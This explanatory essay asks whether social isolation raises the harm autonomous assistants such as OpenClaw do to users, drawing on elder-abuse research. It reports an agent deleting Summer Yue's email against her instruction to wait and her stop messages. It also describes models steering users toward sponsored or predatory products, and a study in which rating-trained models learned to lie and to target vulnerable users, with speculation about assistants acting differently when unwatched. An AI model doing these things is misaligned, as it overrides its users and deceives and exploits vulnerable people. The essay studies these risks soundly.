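# Social isolation of users as a risk factor for harm by autonomous assistants

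## Assistants with broad control and users nobody checks on

An autonomous assistant is an AI system that acts for a person over days or weeks, using that person's accounts and devices, without approval of each step. It can answer letters and pay bills while its user sleeps, and it can make mistakes in doing so. The damage from a mistake depends partly on how soon a person finds it and steps in. Socially isolated users, who have few relationships or little contact with others, may have nobody else to do this. Anyone deciding whether to set up an assistant for an elderly parent or a client therefore has reason to ask whether isolation makes it more dangerous, and by how much.

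### What broad control looks like

Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and colleagues gave a similar definition in 2024. As the MIT AI Risk Repository summarizes it in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), an advanced assistant is an agent that takes requests in ordinary language, then plans and carries out a series of actions for its user in one or more domains. The number of domains makes a large difference. An assistant has broad control when it has access to several parts of a person's life at once, such as messages, money, appointments and home devices. Access to one part can also help it get into another. For example, an assistant that can read text messages can read the codes a bank sends to confirm a login.

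The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. It connects an existing AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, to the files, programs and accounts on a person's computer, and the user sends it orders through a chat app like WhatsApp. Many people run it on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, which they leave on day and night. Deni Ellis Béchard tried the program for Scientific American and forwarded it some voice memos. The assistant downloaded and installed transcription software, then saved the transcripts to the desktop. Béchard then told it to set up whatever it needed to make phone calls, and it called him a little later.

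Users choose how much control they give an assistant, and their choices vary widely. A friend of Béchard's planned to give an assistant a preloaded card with a $100 limit. Composio's *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream* quotes another user, whose assistant could read text messages, including login codes, and sign in to the bank. "In theory, clawdbot could drain my bank account," this user wrote, using OpenClaw's earlier name. Composio is a software vendor with reasons to dwell on OpenClaw's faults, but the description is the user's own.

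Some of this broad control is on by default. An agent with access to messaging can by default send messages across conversations and chat services, according to *Security*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation. First-time setup also creates a job named "Proactive check". According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, this job normally runs every 30 minutes and needs no message from the user to start it. If the user falls silent for ten days, the job can run up to 480 times.

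### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she lost control of her OpenClaw assistant. For weeks it had sorted a small test account, which she called a toy inbox, without trouble. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a weblog on AI.

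The assistant lost that instruction through a routine process called compaction. Every language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. The window holds the conversation and any data the agent has fetched, so a large inbox can fill it. When the window is nearly full, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to compressing a photograph, which discards detail. In Yue's case, the summary kept the task of clearing out old mail but left out the order to wait. Weeks of good results on the toy inbox had not tested compaction, because that inbox was too small to trigger it.

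According to a screenshot of the chat, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 PM what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept issuing commands to trash all mail older than February 15 that was not on its keep list. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

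Accounts of the damage vary. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. In a later message to Yue, quoted in Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, the agent said it had trashed or archived "hundreds of emails". Yue called the episode a rookie mistake and blamed overconfidence. That seems fair, but most people come to trust a tool through the same overconfidence.

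OpenClaw already had a stop command, but it worked only when the word "stop" was sent on its own, and Yue had written other things. Within days, the developers released version 2026.2.24, which added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent, along with equivalents in several other languages (OpenClaw, 2026).

Compaction has changed too. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes software that, by November 2026, kept a copy of the user's active request in the summary, even through repeated compactions, and checked the quality of each summary on new installations. If a summary keeps failing the check, the software stores the best one available and displays a warning. Under this "deliberately lossy" fallback, according to the documentation, older details and pending requests may drop out of what the model sees. The fault that affected Yue is therefore probably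 rarer now but still possible.

### When the user is the only safeguard

Both the stop phrases and the warning depend on somebody looking at the screen. Yue was awake and looking at her phone, could understand the stream of computer commands, and was close enough to reach the machine on foot. Her mail had no other protection, because the agent had the technical power to delete messages the whole time and her order to wait was only a sentence in a conversation.

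A safeguard of this kind fails when the user is incapacitated, deceived or dead. Someone in the hospital after a fall may not see the messages, and someone with dementia may see them but not understand them. Deception is worse in one respect, because it can lead to harm even when the assistant asks first. A user who believes that the caller is from the bank will sincerely approve the transfer. If the user dies, the scheduled jobs keep running until the power, the internet connection or the payment for the model stops.

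Béchard advises treating OpenClaw like a new hire, with few permissions, clear rules and close supervision until it has earned trust. This is sensible for a healthy user, but a new hire also has colleagues who notice when the manager has not come in for a week. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator, which is a reasonable way to keep strangers out but means that the standard setup includes only one person. Tom's Hardware reports that some people who commented on Yue's mishap proposed a second OpenClaw to watch the first. A second program might well have caught the lost instruction, but it would still need a person to alert.

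### Isolation, loneliness and living alone

Social isolation, loneliness and living alone are easy to confuse. NCEA's *Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Elder Maltreatment*, a research brief from the US National Center on Elder Abuse, defines social isolation as the objective state of having few relationships or infrequent contact with others. Loneliness is the distress of having less connection than one wants. Either can occur without the other. Living alone is a household arrangement, which the brief lists among the risk factors for isolation.

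All three are common in old age. According to NCEA, about 25% of people aged 65 and over who live in the community are socially isolated. The brief also cites one study in which 43% of people aged 60 or older reported loneliness, and another in which 19% felt lonely frequently and 29% occasionally.

None of these figures measures the narrower condition that matters most for an assistant's safety, which is that no one would notice the person's absence for days. A lonely widow who lives alone does not meet it if her daughter phones every evening. A married man might meet it if his wife has advanced dementia and nobody else comes to the house. A recluse who doesn't feel lonely might also meet it. The relevant measure is time to discovery, which is how long it takes another person to find out that something has gone wrong. The group with a long time to discovery is probably much smaller than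 the 25% who count as isolated, since many isolated people still have a weekly visitor or a watchful neighbor.

### A simple model of the harm

The example calculations use an imagined user who is 78, lives alone and has $60,000 in savings. Her assistant handles her email, bank account, door lock and heating. How often anyone visits her can vary between examples.

The harm she can expect from the assistant is roughly a product of three numbers:

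expected harm = chance that something goes wrong × loss per day × days until someone stops it

Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance in a given year of starting to pay fraudulent invoices, at $400 a day. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. If a relative checks the account daily and stops the payments after one day, the expected loss is 0.01 × $400 × 1, or $4 a year. If nobody checks for 30 days, the expected loss is $120. If the fraud does happen to a user with $60,000 in savings, she loses $400 in the first case and $12,000 in the second, and she would lose all her savings if the payments continued for 150 days.

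Stopping the harm can take longer than finding it. Yue found out almost at once but needed several more minutes to reach the machine. A neighbor who notices something wrong in the 78-year-old's house may not know that an assistant exists, let alone how to turn it off.

The formula can mislead because it treats loss as steady. Some losses happen all at once. Landymore mentions a researcher at OpenAI who reported losing $450,000 when an OpenClaw agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet gave everything in it to a stranger who had begged for money. Discovering such a loss sooner helps little unless someone can still reverse the payment. Other losses accelerate. If the assistant wrongly switches off the heating in January, this does its user very little harm in the first hour but could kill her by the second night. Multiplying averages also gives too low a result when the numbers rise together.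 For example, a stroke can leave the user unable either to correct the assistant or to call anyone.

Isolation could raise the expected harm in four ways. The most direct is that problems take longer to discover, so the harm continues for more days. Even without ill will or an unusual malfunction, the same fault in the same assistant does more damage in a house that nobody visits.

Isolated users might also suffer more harmful events to begin with. A friend who hears about a guaranteed investment may talk the 78-year-old out of it before she tells the assistant to pay. Research on elder abuse links isolation to mistreatment by other people, though an assistant differs from a human offender and may not be an offender at all.

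An assistant could in principle target people because they are isolated, as a swindler may look for victims whom nobody advises. This would happen if its behavior changed when its information suggested that no one was watching. An assistant with broad control has plenty of such information. For example, the user's inbox shows who writes to them and how rarely. Targeting would raise the chance of a harmful event and probably the daily loss, since whoever picks the victim can also pick the most valuable thing to take. The effects multiply. If isolation doubled the chance of a harmful event and also stretched the delay from one day to thirty, the expected harm would be sixty times as large.

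Finally, the assistant might make its user more isolated. Gabriel and colleagues' list of risks, as summarized in the MIT AI Risk Repository, includes emotional and material dependence on assistants and a decline in social connectedness. Evidence on chatbots and social contact bears on part of this, but an assistant could also isolate its user by taking over errands. If it orders the groceries and deals with the bank, the 78-year-old no longer sees the cashier or the teller, who might have asked after her when she stopped coming. The number of days until someone stops a harmful event would then increase gradually over months of use, and an assessment of her isolation made at installation would go out of date.

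## What elder-abuse research shows about isolation

Most of the evidence on whether isolated people are harmed more often comes from studies of elder abuse, in which the person doing the harm is a spouse, a grown child, a carer or a stranger on the phone. Although questionnaires for isolation exist, most of these researchers measured social support, meaning the help and company that people believe they can get from others. Support is an imperfect proxy for isolation. Someone with no living relatives will often score low, but so may a woman who lives with a husband and two sons and can't count on any of them.

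### Low support and the risk of abuse

The best-known American figures come from *Prevalence and correlates of emotional, physical, sexual, and financial abuse* (Acierno, Hernandez and colleagues, 2010), which surveyed 5,777 people aged 60 or older by dialing random telephone numbers. One in ten reported emotional, physical or sexual mistreatment, or potential neglect, in the past year, and 5.2% reported current financial abuse by a relative. Low social support and an earlier traumatic event were the factors most consistently associated with mistreatment.

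Acierno (2021), in *Elder Abuse and Its Consequences*, reports that 7.9% of people with low support had suffered emotional abuse in the past year, against 2.6% of those with high support. Researchers usually express such a gap as an odds ratio, which is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Here the ratio is 3.2 (7.9/92.1 divided by 2.6/97.4). For physical abuse the rates were 2.5% and 1.0%, and Acierno's regression gives a ratio of 3.0. These ratios are large, but more than nine in ten people with low support reported no emotional abuse.

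Some of the gap probably arises because the questions overlap. One of the four questions on emotional abuse asked whether anyone close had refused to talk to the person or had ignored them for days. Anyone who answers yes has more or less reported low support already. The overlap is worse for neglect, which Acierno and colleagues defined as a need for help that nobody was addressing. People with few helpers will have more such needs whether or not anyone mistreats them.

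The survey also covered only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the abuse or the low support came first. A woman whose husband bullies her may stop seeing her friends, or stop believing that they would help. Melchiorre, Chiatti and colleagues (2013) surveyed 4,467 people aged 60 to 84 in seven European cities for *Social Support, Socio-Economic Status, Health and Abuse among Older People*. They also found that low support was associated with abuse, particularly psychological abuse, but their study has the same limit.

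*The relationship between social support and dimensions of elder maltreatment* (Marzbani, Ayubi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 32 studies from 22 countries and pooled the results of 26. The overall odds ratio for maltreatment among people who lacked support was 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.16 to 1.33. The review's figures by type of abuse are much lower than those from the American survey.

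| Type of abuse | Acierno and colleagues, low against high support | Marzbani and colleagues, pooled studies |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional or psychological | 3.17 (2.14 to 4.69) | 1.55 (1.18 to 2.04) |
| Physical | 2.95 (1.19 to 7.30) | 1.31 (0.42 to 4.11) |
| Neglect | 4.14 (2.34 to 7.35) | 2.02 (0.86 to 4.72) |
| Financial | no link found for abuse by relatives | 0.92 (0.70 to 1.21) |

The pooled ratio of 1.24 has no clear meaning as an effect size, because the studies used different units and the review's methods section does not describe any conversion to a common one. It therefore doesn't show that the true effect is about 24% or that the American survey exaggerates. Some studies compared people with low support to people with high support, as Acierno and colleagues did. Others reported the change in odds for each extra point on a support scale. One European survey has a ratio of 0.98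 per point, which looks like almost no effect, but the scale runs from 12 to 84, and at that rate a difference of thirty points corresponds to about 45% lower odds of abuse. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The pooled results support only the direction of the association, and only for psychological abuse and for maltreatment overall, since the intervals for physical abuse and neglect include 1. All but one of the 32 studies collected data at a single point in time.

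Support may also limit the damage after abuse. Eight years after the American survey, researchers interviewed 183 people who had reported abuse and 591 who had not. According to Acierno's slides, 34% of the victims were depressed, compared with 13% of the others, but only 16% of victims with high support were. The slides also say that support was measured at the first interview, but the National Institute of Justice's *Insights on Adverse Effects of Elder Abuse* (2020) quotes Acierno as saying it was measured at the second. If it was the second, depression may have lowered people's opinion of their support, and the protective effect could be smaller than it appears.

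### Financial abuse and living alone

Money is where an assistant with access to a bank account could do some of its worst damage, and it is also where the link with social support is weakest. Marzbani and colleagues found no clear association. In the American survey, low support predicted every type of abuse except financial exploitation by relatives, according to NAPSA's *Associations between Social Support, Social Networks and Financial Exploitation in Older Adults*, a brief from an American association for adult protective services. (Financial exploitation is the improper use of a person's money or property, whether by someone trusted or by a stranger.)

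The lack of a link between social support and financial abuse is not that surprising when the thief is a relative, because a son who pays the bills and visits on Sundays counts as support. The pooled figure is also questionable. In the review's table, the entry for financial abuse in the American survey is labeled "Use of social services", so it may not measure support at all.

Other studies suggest that the quality of relationships matters more than their number, so having many contacts is poor evidence that someone is safe. Liu, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *The role of social support in elder financial exploitation using a community sample*, studied 395 people aged 60 and over and found that bad interactions with people close to them predicted exploitation after allowing for health, depression and cognition. Han (2024), in *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Age*, found in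 115 older adults that financial vulnerability was associated with the depth of relationships but not their breadth.

*Estimated Incidence and Factors Associated With Risk of Elder Mistreatment* (Burnes, Hancock and colleagues, 2021) had a better design for studying causes. In 2019, the researchers re-interviewed 628 of the New Yorkers who had been interviewed in 2009 at age 60 or older, and counted only abuse that was new since the first interview. Over the ten years, 11.4% suffered some new mistreatment and 8.5% suffered new financial abuse. The study counted only abuse by people in a position of trust, so it left out scams by strangers.

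Living alone in 2009 made no clear difference to the risk, but people who lived with others in 2009 and alone by 2019 had 2.74 times the odds of new financial abuse (interval 1.01 to 7.21). Burnes and colleagues suggest that a husband or wife who helped manage the money was no longer there, and that outsiders then needed access to the accounts.

That explanation is plausible, but the result is weak evidence of cause. It came from an exploratory analysis in which the researchers also tested changes in health, income and physical ability against several kinds of abuse. With that many comparisons, one or two will often look significant by chance, and this result was barely significant. Only about 50 people had suffered new financial abuse.

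The order of events is also unknown, since the move and the abuse both happened within the same ten years. A daughter who had been stealing from her mother's account might have moved out when her mother noticed. The mother would then count as newly alone and newly abused, even though the abuse came first. People also often come to live alone because a spouse has died, and the grief, paperwork or insurance payout that can follow might attract a thief. Burnes and colleagues had no data on social support, or on the mental health, drug use or money problems of the people around each participant.

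The finding on health is firmer because the poor health clearly came before the abuse. People who rated their health as poor in 2009 had 2.80 times the odds of new financial abuse later (1.16 to 6.38). Illness also keeps people at home, so some of the risk that other surveys attribute to low support may come from illness.

### Vulnerability scores and actual losses

Two research groups have looked more closely at loneliness and money, but they measured vulnerability to exploitation, not exploitation itself. Han, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpersonal dysfunction predicts subsequent financial exploitation vulnerability in older adults*, questioned 26 people aged 50 or older every two weeks for six months. According to Abrams in *Social dissatisfaction predicts vulnerability to financial exploitation in older adults*, participants reported how often they had argued with someone, felt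 lonely or rejected, or wished for more or better relationships. They also reported how confident they felt about big financial decisions and how often someone had talked them into spending or donating money.

When a person's loneliness or dissatisfaction rose above its usual level, vulnerability tended to be higher two weeks later. This is stronger evidence than a one-time measurement because it compares each person with themselves and the loneliness comes first. The reverse effect, from vulnerability to later loneliness, was not statistically significant (p = .10), but a sample of 26 people is too small to rule it out. For example, an older man whose nephew has just talked him into a loan may well feel worse about his family afterwards.

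Weissberger (2024), in *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, surveyed 342 Israelis aged 60 or over. Lonelier people scored higher on a 17-question scale of financial vulnerability, but the link was about half as strong among those with high social support as among those with low support. Among the oldest participants with high support, it was no longer statistically significant. Having someone dependable to call may therefore make a lonely person less vulnerable, although this study also measured people at only one point in time. The scale also covers strain in relationships and includes a question about how likely it is that anyone wants to take the person's money. Someone whose brother wants their money would score high on the scale, and probably low on support, without having lost anything.

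In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores on a related six-question scale predict fraud. They studied 304 Americans who had completed the scale in 2018 and answered a question about fraud in 2022. Each extra point was associated with 1.62 times the odds of later fraud. Of the 96 people with the highest scores, 12 later reported fraud, compared with 2 of the 103 with the lowest. The scale therefore has some predictive value, but most high scorers reported no fraud. The study included only 19 fraud cases, the researchers did not ask how much money people lost, and respondents may have counted failed attempts.

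A vulnerability score is therefore a rough warning sign. It cannot provide the chance of a harmful event in the simple model of harm, let alone the loss per day.

DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, came closer to measuring real losses by surveying households that had mailed envelopes to addresses where scammers collect payments. US postal inspectors had intercepted the envelopes. The researchers received 934 completed surveys. Lonelier respondents reported more frequent fraud in the past year. Living with others and frequent contact with friends or family made no difference, although the researchers had expected both to protect people.

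Company may still protect people from scams, because every household in the sample had already answered at least one. If a daughter had thrown away her father's first sweepstakes letter, he would not have entered the study. But among people who do fall for scams, a daily phone call with family evidently isn't enough to stop the next payment if the family doesn't know about the letters.

### How isolation helps an abuser

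DeLiema and colleagues had based their expectation on routine activity theory, which holds that crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is around. A guardian can be a relative who checks the bank statements, or just a neighbor who sees a strange van in the drive.

The simplest way isolation increases risk is that nobody is there to notice the harm, and the intercepted mail shows what can happen as a result. The postal inspectors' first list had 16,903 usable addresses, one for each envelope, but only 2,857 were different. On average, each household had sent scammers about six envelopes during the period the list covered, and nobody had stopped them after the first.

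An isolated person may also have nobody to consult before paying a swindler, so they decide with only their own judgment and what the swindler tells them. Weissberger cites research in which lonely people were easier to persuade, which partly explained why they were more vulnerable to fraud. Weissberger also cites a study in which lonelier fraud victims had lost more money and had more weekly contact with telemarketers, whose calls may have given some of them company.

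An older person who depends on one person may recognize the abuse but have reason to keep quiet about it. If one son does the shopping, the driving and the banking, his mother risks losing all three by accusing him. She also can't easily check what he tells her about her balance, since he is the one who reads the statements.

Finally, the abuser may cause the isolation. NAPSA's brief suggests that families may cut off an older relative, which hides the mistreatment. Swindlers do something similar from a distance. According to DeLiema and colleagues, they persuade victims to keep the relationship secret and to lie to bank staff about the purpose of a transfer. In such cases, low support is partly a result of the abuse, so an odds ratio will overstate how much low support contributes to abuse.

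Offenders may also look for people who seem to be alone. DeLiema and colleagues describe an experiment in which automated replies kept online scammers talking to invented characters. The scammers preferred an older widow to younger characters. She differed from the others in both age and widowhood, so the experiment can't show which attracted the scammers.

### Abuse by people in the same home

People who live with others are often no safer from abuse, even though they have potential witnesses. In Acierno's slides, partners and other relatives account for 88% of the physical abuse of older women and 55% of the physical abuse of older men, while strangers account for under 1% and about 8%, respectively. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Elder abuse commonly committed by relatives, study indicates* (2019) describes a similar pattern for financial abuse in a study of calls alleging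 elder abuse. Callers blamed relatives more often than scammers, and 61.8% of the calls about relatives alleged financial abuse.

Burnes, Rotsaert and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors for elder abuse severity*, examined 2,364 older Canadians who had all been abused in the past year. They scored severity by the number of different abusive acts and how often each had happened. Victims who lived with their abuser had twice the odds of severe rather than mild abuse (interval 1.58 to 2.53). For financial abuse the odds ratio was 42.94, but its size is very uncertain because the interval ran from 11.71 to 157.38.

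A shared home gives the abuser access at all hours with nobody watching, as Burnes and colleagues point out, and gives small quarrels more chances to escalate. The abuser can also control outside contact by answering the phone and deciding who may visit. A person who lives with someone can still have no witness if the only other person in the house is the abuser.

The same study has some of the best evidence that outside contact matters. Victims whose contact with people outside the home had dropped from at least weekly to monthly or less had 1.92 times the odds of severe abuse (1.05 to 3.52). I'd give this result the most weight for an assistant, because how often abuse happens is closer to the model's "days until someone stops it" than whether it happens at all. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the researchers asked about abuse only at the second interview, and by then an abuser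 could have been driving visitors away for years.

Living alone is sometimes riskier than living with others. In *Prevalence and Associated Factors of Elder Mistreatment in a Rural Community*, a survey of 2,000 older people in rural China, those who lived alone were more likely to report mistreatment. The risk seems to depend on who else is in the home and on the kind of abuse. A woman is at greater risk of violence living with a violent husband than living alone, but a sensible husband may be the best protection against fraud by outsiders.

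### The people surveys miss

All of these figures probably undercount abuse, and the most isolated people are among the hardest to count. A telephone survey reaches only people who pick up and are free to talk. Burnes and colleagues' New York study, the European survey and Weissberger's study all excluded people with cognitive impairment. By the time of the second New York interviews, 946 of the 2,964 people who had agreed to a follow-up had died, and another 602 were in nursing homes or could not take part. Those who did take part were healthier and richer than those who did not.

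Weissberger's participants were recruited by snowball sampling, in which researchers find people through personal contacts, so the study was very unlikely to reach recluses. In the Canadian study, 95% of the victims had weekly or daily contact with people outside the home, and only 113 had less. Research on "low support" is therefore mostly about people with modest support, and it provides little evidence about people whose absence nobody would notice for days.

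Interviewing someone else about the older person doesn't fix this. Acierno, Hernandez-Tejada and colleagues also tried interviewing proxies, as they describe in *National Elder Mistreatment Study* (2008), the full report on the American survey. The proxies were of no use in identifying abuse, except financial exploitation by relatives. The most isolated people would also have no proxy to interview.

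Victims may also fail to report fraud. DeLiema and colleagues wrote only to households that had answered a scam by mail, yet 34.6% of the respondents reported no fraud in the past year. Some may have paid more than a year earlier or lived with the person who paid, and others presumably still believed the prize was real.

Official records miss most cases of elder abuse. The Association of Health Care Journalists cites an estimate that only one case in 14 reaches the authorities, and Burnes and colleagues conclude from the New York research that services see a small minority of cases. Reported cases are also a skewed sample, because somebody had to notice the abuse and make a call. An agency that judged the danger of isolation from its own files would therefore see too few of the people nobody checks on.

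The true odds ratio is not necessarily higher than the published ones. Someone with no visitors has no one to witness abuse, but also no visiting relatives who could steal from them. There is no good data on extremely isolated people, but abuse by relatives might even be rarer among them, while fraud by strangers and neglect might be more common.

### What carries over to a machine

An isolated person has few others around to notice harm. This risk applies to assistants in almost the same way as to human abusers, because it doesn't depend on the offender's motives. If an assistant pays false invoices, the payments show up on a bank statement that nobody else reads, just as a nephew's thefts would.

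Relying on one source is a risk with assistants too. The imagined 78-year-old may learn her bank balance, her appointments and the contents of her mail only from the assistant, so she would have nothing to check its mistakes against. Like the mother who depends on her son, she may also put up with a lot before turning it off, because she would lose help with everything at once.

When the offender is still human, the research on fraud applies directly. A swindler who talks someone into a transfer has the same motives whether the victim mails a check or tells the assistant to pay, and the assistant only makes paying easier.

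Much of what drives relatives to abuse has no obvious counterpart in software. Acierno's slides describe people who abuse older men as more likely to be unemployed, in legal trouble or using drugs or alcohol. *Financial Exploitation of the Elderly* describes research in which theft combined with abuse or neglect was more likely when the victim was supporting the abuser financially and got no money in return. An assistant has no debts or addictions, and it doesn't resent its user over decades of family conflict. It could still have faults that do as much damage, but research on abusive relatives can't be used to estimate how common those faults are.

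The odds ratio of about 3 should not go straight into the simple model, because an unknown part of it comes from the abusers' own troubles, from overlapping questions, and from abuse that caused the isolation. Using it would raise the invented 1% chance of fraudulent payments to roughly 3%, and the expected loss over 30 unnoticed days from $120 to about $360. On this evidence alone, it is more defensible to assume the same chance of a malfunction for isolated and well-connected users, a somewhat higher chance of fraud by outsiders for lonely users, and a longer delay before problems are noticed when nobody else looks at the accounts.

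## Whether an assistant would harm an isolated user more

Some causes of harm depend on who the user is, and for those it is not reasonable to assume that isolated and well-connected users face the same chance of a malfunction. An assistant can harm its user because it makes an ordinary error, serves its developer's commercial interest, is controlled or deceived by another person, or learned in training to manipulate people. Isolation can make all four kinds of harm last longer, and it probably makes harm by human offenders more frequent. Nobody appears to have tested whether assistants themselves treat isolated people worse, although a 2024 experiment shows how they could come to do so.

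### Ordinary error

Ordinary errors include a misread date, a payment to the wrong account, and a lost instruction like the one that led an assistant to delete Summer Yue's email. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says leading systems still struggle to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. An assistant that misreads an invoice would presumably do so whether or not the user is isolated, so isolation should mainly affect how long the error goes uncorrected.

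The same error can still do more damage to someone with less support. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in health care and finance to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions that contained no personal details. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a client's profile and once with one. Ratings of the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable client.

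The study treated isolation as one part of vulnerability, alongside low income, illness and poor access to help, so its share of the drop is unknown. The researchers also did not check the ratings against a large set of expert judgments. In a second experiment, they added up to five facts about the client to each question, but the answers for vulnerable clients were still less safe than they appeared when judged without a profile. An assistant told that its user lives alone may therefore still give advice that suits someone with help nearby.

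*GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. A young person would probably manage, but an older one might fall and, if nobody is due to visit, might lie on the floor for days. The researchers gave ten models 500 questions that are risky for older people. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77% for GPT-4.1 mini. These figures overstate how often answers were harmful, because an answer also counted as unsafe if it avoided the harm but failed to mention the danger. The researchers name isolation as one reason older people are vulnerable, but did not compare isolated users with others.

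### The developer's commercial interest

A developer may earn more when the assistant makes a worse choice for its user. A legal duty of loyalty would address this kind of conflict. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, simulated the conflict with a flight-booking assistant whose instructions suggested but did not require favoring sponsored airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as an equivalent one. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

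The models also responded to clues about the user's wealth. They recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time when the user seemed well-off and 48.6% of the time when the user seemed disadvantaged. Models can therefore infer a person's circumstances and adjust their behavior, in this case mostly in favor of disadvantaged users. This favorable treatment did not reliably extend to harmful products. GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory loan in 71% of trials, and when *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the study, two older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. Neither study varied how many friends or relatives the user had.

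Users are poor at noticing this kind of steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search engine, 22.4% picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Only 22.3% of that chatbot group reported any bias. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% picked a sponsored book, a drop that could be due to chance.

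A daughter who visits every week would not notice the steering either, unless she checked the assistant's purchases and compared prices. If she did, she could cancel an overpriced subscription that would otherwise renew every month. Isolation may therefore make commercial harm last longer, but these experiments give no evidence that it makes such harm more frequent.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, first asking for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-source models. But the user has to know to ask, and an assistant that reorders groceries overnight gets no such request. A general instruction to put the customer first is less dependable. When Wu and colleagues tried one, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

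These experiments show what models do when a company tells them to sell, which differs from what assistants on the market do now. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI tests ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users on its free and Go plans, and its other paid plans have no ads. Anthropic promises that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses. The commercial risk therefore depends heavily on the product and the plan.

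### People who control or deceive the assistant

A relative who sets up the 78-year-old's assistant may keep the password, which gives him remote access to her messages, bank account and door lock. Good evidence on relatives who misuse assistants is lacking, but he is in a similar position to the son who reads the bank statements to his mother. His position may be stronger, because he could also tell the assistant to decline her friends' invitations, which would isolate her and make him less likely to be caught.

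An outsider can also deceive the assistant without speaking to the user. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested a shopping agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated store. The agent bought the best product every time until the store placed sponsored products near the top of the search results. Its success rate then fell to 63.3%, although the store labeled those products as sponsored and the agent could re-sort the list. When the store moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, the agent's purchases of it rose from 0 of 60 to 48 of 60. A user's friends offer no protection at the moment of purchase, because the store's placement influences the assistant rather than the user.

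Human offenders can choose their victims, and isolation may affect that choice. A swindler who writes to the 78-year-old and gets replies only from her assistant might conclude that nobody else reads her mail. Isolation is most likely to change how often harm happens and to whom, as well as how long it lasts, when a human offender is choosing the victim. The size of this effect is unknown. Bengio and colleagues describe criminal use of AI for scams as well documented, but they report little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

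An assistant could also protect isolated people from fraud, and they might benefit more than anyone else, because even a moderately good adviser would be an improvement for someone with nobody else to ask. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, the best models recognized up to 95% of the risky questions when asked directly whether they were safe, but models often failed to act on the risks they recognized. Adding a step that analyzed the risk before answering raised DeepSeek-V3.2's share of safe answers from 39.6% to 91.8%. This protection disappears if the swindler or the nephew controls the assistant.

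### Manipulation learned from users' ratings

In the experiment closest to the question of targeting, a model learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a developer trains a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Developers have reasons to do this, since the ratings are free and satisfied customers come back.

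The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model to be more likely to produce conversations like the best-rated ones and less likely to produce ones like the worst-rated. They repeated this with each new version until the ratings stopped rising. The training covered four settings.

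| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking assistance | No mention of a failed booking | To lie about the failure or discourage the trip |
| Action advice | A good experience after a risky choice | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

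At first, bad behavior could earn good ratings from every simulated user, and harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by making most users independent and having them rate sound advice more highly. Only a minority were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

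Suppose that 98 of 100 users reward sober advice with a thumbs up and the other two reward encouragement to drink. Giving everyone sober advice gets 98 thumbs up, giving everyone encouragement gets two, and giving each group the response it rewards gets 100. Training that maximizes ratings therefore favors telling the groups apart, however few the vulnerable users are, provided that something about them lets the model identify them. The result held even when the researchers removed the description of these users as gullible and left other clues.

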